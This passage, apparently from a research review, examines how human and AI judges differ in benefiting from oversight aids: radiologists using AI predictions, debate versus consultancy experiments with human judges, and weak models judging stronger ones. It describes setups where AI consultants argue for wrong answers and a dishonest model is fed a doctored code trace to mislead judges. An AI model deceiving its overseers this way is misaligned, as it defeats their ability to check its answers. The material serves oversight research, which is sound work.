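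The average hid gains on some cases and losses on others. Radiologists did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own answer, but made those who had been confident that a finding was absent perform worse. This second pattern would not appear if radiologists had kept their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the AI only when they didn't. They seem to have blended the AI's prediction with their own view even when their own view was better.

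To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist arrives at a probability after seeing the AI's:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log-odds without AI)

Someone who combined the information perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. In this model, they also treated the AI's prediction as an independent second opinion, even though it was based on the same X-ray and so included some evidence they had already used.

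An invented example shows how these errors interact. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI also says 40%. If it is reacting to the same shadow, it has added nothing and the radiologist should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent will notice only that 40% is well above the usual 15%, and count this as new evidence:

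- evidence from the AI = ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.15/0.85) = 1.33
- own log-odds = ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41
- log-odds with AI = 0.26 × 1.33 + 0.88 × (−0.41) = −0.01, or a probability of about 50%

The radiologist has become too confident that the finding is present, even though the two opinions were identical. If the AI had instead noticed something entirely separate from the shadow, the correct answer would have been 72%, so 50% would have been too low. The same habits can therefore make a radiologist respond too much to one prediction and too little to another.

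Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make decisions worse, provided that people weigh their own evidence correctly, because they still move in the right direction, though not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can move them in the wrong direction. According to the team's model, this happened in 22.5% of the assessments, and in those cases AI increased the radiologists' average error by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In another 25.1%, where the model predicted that AI would help, AI reduced error by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, where the model made no firm prediction, error rose by about 3 points. The team did not preregister the model, but unlike the rival models they tested, it explains why uncertain AI predictions did harm.

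Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their judgments worse. If the radiologist in the example gave the AI's evidence its full weight but still counted the shadow twice, their answer would rise from 50% to about 73%, when it should be 40%. Even a perfectly calibrated radiologist would have to judge how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, which they can't tell from a probability alone.

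These habits varied in strength among radiologists, and 48% of them improved with AI on the two main findings. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists actually behaved, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

### From predictions to arguments

In all of these experiments, the AI gave people only a number, such as an estimate of a person's age or a probability of pneumonia, without an explanation, critique or debate. An explanation might have helped the radiologist in the example, because an AI that pointed to the faint shadow would have shown that its prediction was based on the same evidence. But an explanation might also have made the prediction more persuasive without making it more informative.

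Weak evaluators may also no longer gain more than strong ones when the aid is a chatbot's answer. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which help from ChatGPT lowered performance on a maths task, particularly among less able participants, who struggled to recognise its misleading answers, a skill that evaluators don't need when they copy a probability.

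Calibration without AI may also be a poor guide to calibration with it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites work by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about 4, a larger error than they made without it. However, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who were more confident in themselves were more accurate, and that advice from generative AI did not significantly change this relationship. Both findings could be true, because everyone can become overconfident while the more accurate people remain the most confident. An organisation choosing evaluators by their calibration would do better to measure it while they use the aid.

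## Experiments with human judges in scalable oversight

Researchers in scalable oversight choose questions that their judges can hardly answer alone, whereas a radiologist can diagnose most patients without AI and anyone can make a fair guess at a stranger's age. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design, called sandwiching. The judges know less than the AI system, but the researchers have the correct answers, either from experts or from a text that the judges can't see. If an aid brings the judges up to expert accuracy, that is some reason to hope it would also let experts oversee a system that knows more than they do.

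Sandwiching works best when the judges all know equally little about the subject. That helps researchers test an aid, but with most differences in knowledge removed, they can't easily find out which judges it suits. Judges can still differ in how well they question a chatbot, search the web or resist a persuasive argument, and a few of the experiments contain some evidence about these differences.

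### Talking to an unreliable chatbot

Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early and influential test. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that made mistakes. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long stories that participants could not read in full in the five minutes they had. On both kinds of question, people with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

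Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found a pattern that doesn't fit this explanation well. In 399 conversations about factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent the model no messages at all. In a replication with a stronger model, the gap was wider, at 3.6 messages against 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

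In the simple model of knowing and deferring, even the novice beat the AI this way, without assessing any of its arguments. This advantage disappears once the AI knows everything the novice knows.

The number of messages is only indirect evidence of what people did. Hard questions probably take more messages and lead to more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. The analysis also counted each conversation as a separate data point, so a few talkative and inaccurate participants could have produced much of the pattern. Comparing each person's long conversations with their short ones would help to rule this out.

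On the questions about stories, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy. Participants couldn't have known these answers beforehand, yet they still outperformed the model. Deferring when unsure therefore can't fully explain Bowman and colleagues' results.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Reading comprehension also became the standard test for debate. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can quote from it, while the judge sees only their arguments and quotations. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text.

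Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tried longer debates between people and hired about half of New York University's debating team. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for an answer that was right half the time. The judge did not know whether the consultant's answer was right. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

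Some of these judges may have been much better than others. Two of the authors judged 36 of the debates and got every one right. If each verdict had only the average 84% chance of being right, this would happen about once in 500 attempts. But nobody had predicted this result, and authors who have designed an experiment may know better than other judges what to look for. One of the two thought that more careful judging could raise average accuracy to at least 90%. However, the team attributed 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which even an excellent judge might not have been able to correct.

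Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models, and human judges who hadn't read the stories reached 88% accuracy. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that these judges were reasonably well calibrated. The main results of both experiments are averages over judges, so they can't show whether debate helped some judges more than others.

In both experiments, judges also had less information than the debaters, but not necessarily less skill. Anyone who read the story could have checked the arguments. But a quotation may not help an evaluator who has the full text of a surgical case and doesn't understand surgery.

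### Non-programmers judge computer code

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to test debate with a real skill gap between judges and debaters. They showed non-programmers a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output the code would produce. Either two language models argued for opposite answers, or one model argued for a randomly chosen answer. Judges could also search the web, but on average they visited less than one site per session.

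The team ran two pilots with five judges, all of whom had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. The team reported each judge's scores in the first pilot, but each had answered only four questions, so one lucky guess could raise a judge's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

They abandoned the project because the models were poor at defending wrong answers. On easy questions, GPT-4 Turbo couldn't argue competently for the wrong output. For the second pilot, the team switched to harder questions and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at lying. They removed the hints and gave the dishonest model a doctored step-by-step record of the code running, but both the honest and dishonest models made too many obvious mistakes on the harder questions.

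As a result, the judges did well even in consultancy, where a capable liar should have fooled them about half the time. The researchers concluded that they hadn't created the situation they wanted to study, and did not count the result as evidence against debate. The same problem would affect a study of individual differences. If the AI can't mislead even people who know nothing about programming, experts and novices will appear equally good at judging.

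### Chatting about law, medicine and Lojban

In the experiments on debate, a judge who always believed the consultant would have been right half the time. Real AI systems are usually right more often than that, so it is harder to do better than trusting them. Recchia and colleagues therefore used open consultancy, in which the AI system defends the answer it prefers. When they published their results, they knew of no oversight method that had beaten open consultancy in a public test with human judges and a leading model.

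In their preliminary experiment, 192 online participants each chatted with GPT-3.5, an older model, about four questions. There was one question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers.

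After the conversations, people who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The model was right 75% of the time when the researchers asked it directly. Reading both arguments did seem to help on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), though this was an exploratory result.

Each of the 192 participants had exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly, and Recchia and colleagues found that 72 of them got it right. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from the information it gave them, or did both. This kind of questioning is closer to real oversight than deferring to the model is, but it may fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at hiding its mistakes.

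The team also tested participants' reasoning. Participants who were better with numbers were more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), as were those better at judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises (0.15). Scores on a logic puzzle and a test of resisting tempting wrong answers did not predict accuracy. None of the scores significantly predicted accuracy in the team's regressions.

These results are weak evidence that reasoning ability doesn't matter, because four questions measure a person's accuracy very poorly. Even if everyone had the same 71% chance of being right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. A strong relationship between reasoning ability and true accuracy could therefore look weak. The regressions also included no interaction between reasoning ability and the arguments, so they can't show whether better reasoners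 gained more from reading both sides.

### Research guides and 20 minutes of searching

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted more committed judges. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a miniature version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants:

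1. rated how likely each of the two answers was to be right;
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always;
3. rated the two answers again;
4. spent about 20 minutes searching the web, without using other AI systems;
5. gave a final rating.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. About half of the participants also received a research guide with each answer, in which GPT-4 listed six questions to investigate. For example, a guide to a Lojban translation suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

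People with guides were right 73% of the time and people without them 74% (p = 0.19). The margin of error on this difference was about 2 points, so the guides probably didn't help much on average. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guides did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. The second wave of 39 people, who had clearer instructions and earned an extra $15 for each right answer, showed no such difference. But the second wave was also smaller, so we can't tell whether these changes explain the different result.

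The guides were poor. Experts reviewed those for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Better guides might have helped, and might have helped some people more than others.

### Growing confidence in wrong answers

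Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after doing their own research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, but by less. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and one wrote that the only possible conclusion was that the AI was right.

A person who searches for a problem in an AI's answer and finds none has some reason to be more confident in it. Suppose people start out 75% sure of the answer, and a search exposes a wrong answer 20% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing should then become 79% sure. But when the answer is wrong, one person in five would find the error and drop to 0%, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 63%.

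In the experiment, participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose with more research. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have given too much weight to evidence that agreed with the AI, but the participants' searches may also have turned up misleading information. An organisation that gives its evaluators more time to check answers may therefore make them more confident but no more accurate.

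### Why experience made no visible difference

Participants reported whether they had professional experience in medicine or law, and whether they had ever learned a constructed language such as Esperanto. Neither these factors nor native-level English was significantly associated with performance (p ≥ 0.26). The experiment had little chance of detecting an effect, so these results don't show that expertise is irrelevant.

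Few participants had relevant experience. Including a small extra group, Recchia and colleagues counted 16 people with medical experience, ten with legal experience and three who had learned a constructed language. The statistical model also estimated a single effect for each kind of experience, covering all the questions and ratings from both before and after people saw the AI's answer. If people with legal experience did better on the legal questions, their ordinary results on the surgery and Lojban questions would have diluted that advantage.

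The model also had no interaction term for experience and the research guide, so it could not show whether experienced people gained more or less from it. Adding one would not have helped much, because there were at most ten lawyers, or about five in each group. The result is therefore not evidence against matching aids to expertise.

### Ten people without AI

The most interesting evidence on individual differences comes from the extra group, ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. On average they were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. But their scores varied far more:

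| | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer and research guide | About 53 | 73% | 6 points |
| AI answer only | About 53 | 74% | 4 points |
| No AI | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

If everyone had the same 74% chance of being right on each of 48 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points in their scores. The scores of people who saw AI answers varied no more than this, most likely because most of them accepted most of the same answers. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored exactly 75%.

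The spread in scores among people without AI was about twice what chance would produce, so they probably differed in how well they could research an unfamiliar subject. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone among the 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost everyone.

Perhaps seeing the AI's answer helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones. If it had moved all four of these people to 74%, the best two would have lost about 14 and 16 points, and the worst two would have gained about 16 and 24. That would be a large crossover interaction. The top scores probably include some luck, but the best researcher's true accuracy would still be around 85% after allowing for it.

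This is only a hypothesis, because the team did not randomly assign people to work without AI, had not planned that group in advance, and never measured the same person with and without AI. Someone who researches well alone might also be good at noticing the AI's mistakes. The hypothesis would be fairly cheap to test by giving the same people AI answers on half the questions and none on the other half.

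The team hoped that AI systems could learn from the best judges. They trained a later model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of how the top two had done their research, but it did no better than GPT-4o did when simply asked the questions. They had also tried to get GPT-3.5 to imitate each participant's questioning in the preliminary experiment. One person's long conversations raised its accuracy from 75% to about 85%, perhaps because they gave the model more chances to reconsider. No other participant's conversations raised it nearly as much.

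### Judges with different beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is the only study here that recruited judges because they differed, and it selected them for their beliefs rather than their skill. From 650 people who answered a survey about COVID-19, the researchers chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

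Judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as a claim that cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They gave a first verdict, had three rounds of discussion with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and gave a second verdict. The models could cite sources, but judges had to rely on what the models told them. In consultancy, the single model argued for an answer that was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

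| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Accuracy before and after consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Debate's lead in final accuracy | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics equally, by about 7 points. The paper emphasises that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, but this was because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptics more accurate. The difference in debate's advantage between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the true difference is as large as the estimate, the study would have needed about three and a half times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

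The published figures also allow a comparison of how often judges reached the right verdict with honest and dishonest consultants:

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 86% | 82% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 29% | 47% |

Sceptics were much better at resisting a wrong consultant and only slightly worse at accepting a right one. People who distrust official advice may also be slower to trust a chatbot. But each group had only 34 people, so a few unusually trusting or stubborn ones could account for part of the gap.

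The sceptics' lead depends on how often the AI is right. If judges reacted in the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, mainstream judges would be right about 80% of the time and sceptics about 78%. Distrust helps far more with a consultant that is wrong half the time than with most real AI systems. An organisation that recruited distrustful evaluators because of such an experiment might find that they reject too many good answers.

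Judges were also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, where zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges did worse after consultancy than if they had always answered 50%. Consultants most easily misled judges who had been unsure. Among judges who were initially right but had little confidence, 41% switched to the wrong answer after consultancy, compared with 12% after debate.

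The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious flaw. Everyone did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first verdicts were only about 2 points more accurate, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but careful judges may benefit more from hearing an argument. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection, but not of the extra practice.

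The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics. It also used AI models as judges, some of which imitated the human participants.

### Few tests of individual differences

| Experiment | Judges | What they lacked | Aid | Evidence on differences between judges |
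|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | People answering questions with a chatbot | Knowledge, or time to read a story | Conversation | Messages per conversation, not per person |
| Michael and colleagues | People including two of the authors | The story | Debate between people | Two judges right in all 36 of their debates |
| Khan and colleagues | Non-experts | The story | Debate between AI models | None in the main results |
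| New York University pilots | 5 non-programmers | Ability to read code | Debate between AI models | Scores based on four questions each |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary | 192 online participants | Knowledge of the subjects | Conversation, with or without arguments for both answers | Weak correlations with two reasoning tests |
| Recchia and colleagues, main | 106 freelancers | Mostly, knowledge of the subjects | AI answer and web search, with or without a guide | No significant association with experience |
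| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 34 mainstream and 34 sceptical judges | The models' sources | Debate or consultancy | Interaction with belief not significant (p = 0.13) |

Only the last of these experiments was designed to compare different kinds of judge, and those judges differed in their beliefs. None of the experiments gave both experts and novices the same questions with and without an oversight aid. The experiments therefore can't show whether Irving and Askell were right to suspect that debate does harm when judges fall below some threshold of ability.

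Recchia and colleagues recorded each person's probabilities before and after the AI's answer on 48 questions, and published the data. Researchers could still use split sampling on these data to test whether people who were better calibrated at the start improved more. Differences in initial knowledge would be harder to study this way, because most participants began close to guessing. That would require recruiting surgeons and lawyers and having them answer questions both inside and outside their fields.

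## Experiments with AI models as judges

When the judges are AI models, researchers can easily test strong and weak ones on the same questions and debates, with and without an oversight aid, and run as many trials as they can pay for. A model also keeps no memory of earlier trials unless the researchers supply it. It can therefore judge the same case with and without the aid, and the first judgment will not influence the second, whereas a radiologist would come to the second reading having already seen the case.

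A judge's gain from an aid can be measured more precisely when the judge answers more questions. The standard error of the measured gain is about 7 percentage points for a person who answers 80 questions with the aid and 80 without, and about 2 points for a model that answers 1,152 each way. But a study of four models has only four data points for the relationship between capability and gain, however precise each one is.

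Experiments with models also reveal little about how particular human traits affect judging. A more capable model usually knows more, reasons better and handles long texts better, so comparing two models can't show whether knowledge or working memory matters more in people. Models have no obvious equivalent of need for cognition, and they don't tire of reading transcripts. Weak models may respond to arguments differently from people who know little. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgments through debate but weaker AI models did not.

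### Four judges, one set of debaters

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a large experiment with AI models as judges (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. These models are far behind those of 2026, but the design is still useful because it varied the judge while keeping the debaters the same.

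Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers each. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less skilled. The ninth task used images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. However, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge probably makes consultancy easy to beat. A harder test is whether debate beats letting the judge answer alone, and here the results depended on the judge:

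| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When no information was hidden from the judges, debate made both the weakest and the strongest judge less accurate. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters no more capable than itself. This resembles the invented example in which a judge with intermediate knowledge gained most from debate. But the evidence that intermediate judges gain most is weak, because GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equally good judges and only one of them gained significantly.

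In tasks where the researchers normally hid the article from the judge, every judge did best when they let it read the full article. Even a weak model did better with the full text than with passages that two stronger models chose for it.

The judges' training may also have put debate at a disadvantage. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions, so judging debates may be unfamiliar to them. Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges for this task. If they are right, some of Gemma's failure could have come from a lack of training with the format rather than low ability.

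### When the AI chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy, where Gemini Pro 1.5 chose to argue for the right answer on 84% of the text questions in which nothing was hidden from the judges. The judges were about equally convinced whether it had chosen rightly or wrongly, so their verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A judge who accepted 80% of answers, whether right or wrong, would be correct about 70% of the time (0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 16%), compared with 84% for a judge who accepted every answer.

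In open debate, one debater chooses its side and the other has to oppose it. Judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice in this format, but they also rejected more right ones. On the questions with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in open debate and open consultancy. The weaker judges were less accurate in open debate, possibly because a weak judge who hears an objection to every answer rejects too many good ones.

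### A critic that can agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, used newer models and did not force any model to argue against a correct answer. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

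The problems came from competitive programming and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the next grid exactly. Computers can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

They measured verdicts by macro-F1. This calculates a score separately for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts and averages the two:

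F1 = 2 × (right verdicts of that kind) / (all verdicts of that kind + all answers of that kind)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41, because the F1 score for the "incorrect" class is zero. A judge who rejects half of the incorrect solutions and a tenth of the correct ones has an accuracy of 78% and a macro-F1 of 0.71. Macro-F1 suits oversight because it penalises blind acceptance, but a gain of 30 points in macro-F1 can correspond to a gain of only 8 points in accuracy.

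The table shows how often each model could solve the problems itself, how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy, and, for correct verdicts only, how often the judge checked the solution for itself.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
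| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant, but the last two differences were not. Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B, which had been too lenient, mainly by leading them to reject more wrong solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject solutions when it had no arguments to read, and debate helped it mainly by leading it to accept more correct ones.

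Some of the gain came from a poor baseline. The original instructions encouraged judges to be sceptical, which made them reject many more correct solutions without making their acceptances much more reliable. With simpler instructions, the gain for Qwen3.5-35B shrank but remained significant.

### One objection was enough

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, Elasky and colleagues found no significant difference between a full debate and one that stopped after the critic's opening statement, and the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

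One of the programming problems shows why a single message can be enough. The task was to construct a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, the number of points, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge checked the sample cases, which all passed, and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and a case where the program failed. The case had three points and a requested total of 3, but the minimum for three points is 5. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

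The judge only had to check one small claim, which didn't require being able to write the program, and further argument added little after that. Rebuttals might still matter if developers use debate to train models, because debaters could learn to use them better, but neither experiment tested this.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them is not enough, since the critic was in all five pairings.

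A failure by gpt-oss-20B, acting as the judge, illustrates the second condition. The critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge drew up a table that looked like a careful check, but its row for n = 0 relied on a special case that wasn't in the program, and the judge confidently rejected the objection. This judge had checked solutions for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but only 31% after debate. Testing how carefully it worked without a critic would therefore have been a misleading guide to how carefully it worked with one.

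Neither condition seems strictly necessary. Suppose the judge and the critic each assess 70% of solutions correctly, with independent errors. They will agree and be right on 49% of solutions, agree and be wrong on 9%, and disagree on 42%. If the judge correctly resolves 80% of the disagreements, its accuracy rises to about 83%, even though the critic is no better than the judge. If instead the critic is right 90% of the time, a judge who copies its answers will also be right 90% of the time. But that judge would offer no protection against a mistaken or dishonest critic, so checking still matters for oversight.

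The experiment also can't separate the effects of the two conditions. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge and the judge checked less often, so either could explain the failures.

Checking also helps only if the judge is competent to do it. Elasky and colleagues found that the least capable judges made more reasoning errors when they did check. Kenton and colleagues had found that asking judges to reason before answering either did not affect their accuracy or reduced it, perhaps because weak judges trusted their own poor reasoning over the debaters' better arguments.

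### Capable models that judge research poorly

Unlike code and puzzles, much of what people would like AI systems to evaluate has no answer that a computer can check, and a very capable model may still not be good at evaluating it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed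 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best models at general agentic tasks.

Even Fable's score is weak evidence of skill. Its margin of error is about 10 points, and it was the best of 19 models. If 19 models had each guessed once on every pair, the best would be expected to score about 60%. However, Fable improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. This suggests it had some real ability. Models released after Fable, such as Claude Opus 5, did no better, and none scored clearly above chance.

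Some of the models' mistakes came from judging by the wrong standard. The models received the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but they often did so anyway. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

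The comparison with people flatters the researchers somewhat, because they could talk to each other and the models could not. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise this figure, which was 49% afterwards. What seems to have changed is how much their confidence meant:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
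|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |

Researchers may therefore have learned which of their opinions to trust by talking to a colleague. This reading is tentative because each figure for strong confidence is based on only about 70 comparisons. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, but 44% to differing expectations about what would work or views of what makes research valuable.

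Models do much better when experiments give them clear results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), 20 models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less than half of the computing time for experiments. It could see the result of each experiment and change its plan. Neither a judge of research proposals nor an evaluator who has to approve a plan before anyone carries it out gets such feedback.

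### Whether there is a threshold

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of capability, much as Irving and Askell had suspected. Their results fit this, since debate helped in the three most capable of the five pairings of judge and critic. But if capability made no difference, this pattern would still occur by chance one time in ten. Each judge also had a different critic, and the more capable judges had more capable critics, so the threshold could be in the critic's capability instead of the judge's.

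Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debate even though it solved only 13% of the puzzles, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit. So if there is a threshold for benefiting from debate, it isn't a fixed level of skill at solving the problems. It is more likely to be a level of skill at checking objections, and the level required probably varies between tasks.

Kenton and colleagues' design is better for finding a threshold because all their judges faced the same debaters. Their weakest judge was the only one that didn't benefit from debate when the article was hidden from the judges, as the threshold model predicts. But on questions with nothing hidden, the strongest judge lost accuracy too. So a judge above the threshold may still not benefit from debate if the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't.

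*TASTE* can't answer this question because its models had no critic to help them. A model that can only guess which of two research proposals is better might still recognise a fatal flaw once a critic points it out, as the weaker model did with the tree problem. Researchers could test this by giving the same critiques to judges from one model family, ranging from very weak to very strong. That could locate a threshold for those models, but researchers would still need human judges to find out where people fall relative to it.

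## Ways of matching evaluators to tasks and aids

An organisation that wants more accurate checking can select better evaluators, send each case to someone who knows its subject, choose an aid to suit each evaluator, or train the evaluators it has. These policies depend on different facts about people:

| Policy | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Select the best evaluators | Some people judge more accurately than others |
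| Send each task to someone who knows its domain | Different people are good at different subjects |
| Choose the aid to suit the evaluator | Different aids are best for different people |
| Train evaluators | Training raises accuracy on average |

Only choosing an aid for each evaluator requires an aptitude-treatment interaction, meaning that an aid's benefit depends on the evaluator's traits. If the aids cost the same, the interaction must be a crossover, where different aids work best for different evaluators, because otherwise everyone should get whichever aid is better. Selecting evaluators by skill requires only lasting differences in skill, and works even when an aid helps everyone equally.

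Sending cases to specialists helps only if evaluators' skills vary by subject. Suppose a lawyer judges 85% of contracts and 60% of surgical cases correctly, and a surgeon does the reverse. They average 72.5% if they share the cases at random and 85% if each takes the cases in their own field. This gain does not require an aid. Differences in how much evaluators benefit from training matter only when there are too few places to train everyone.

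### What matching is worth

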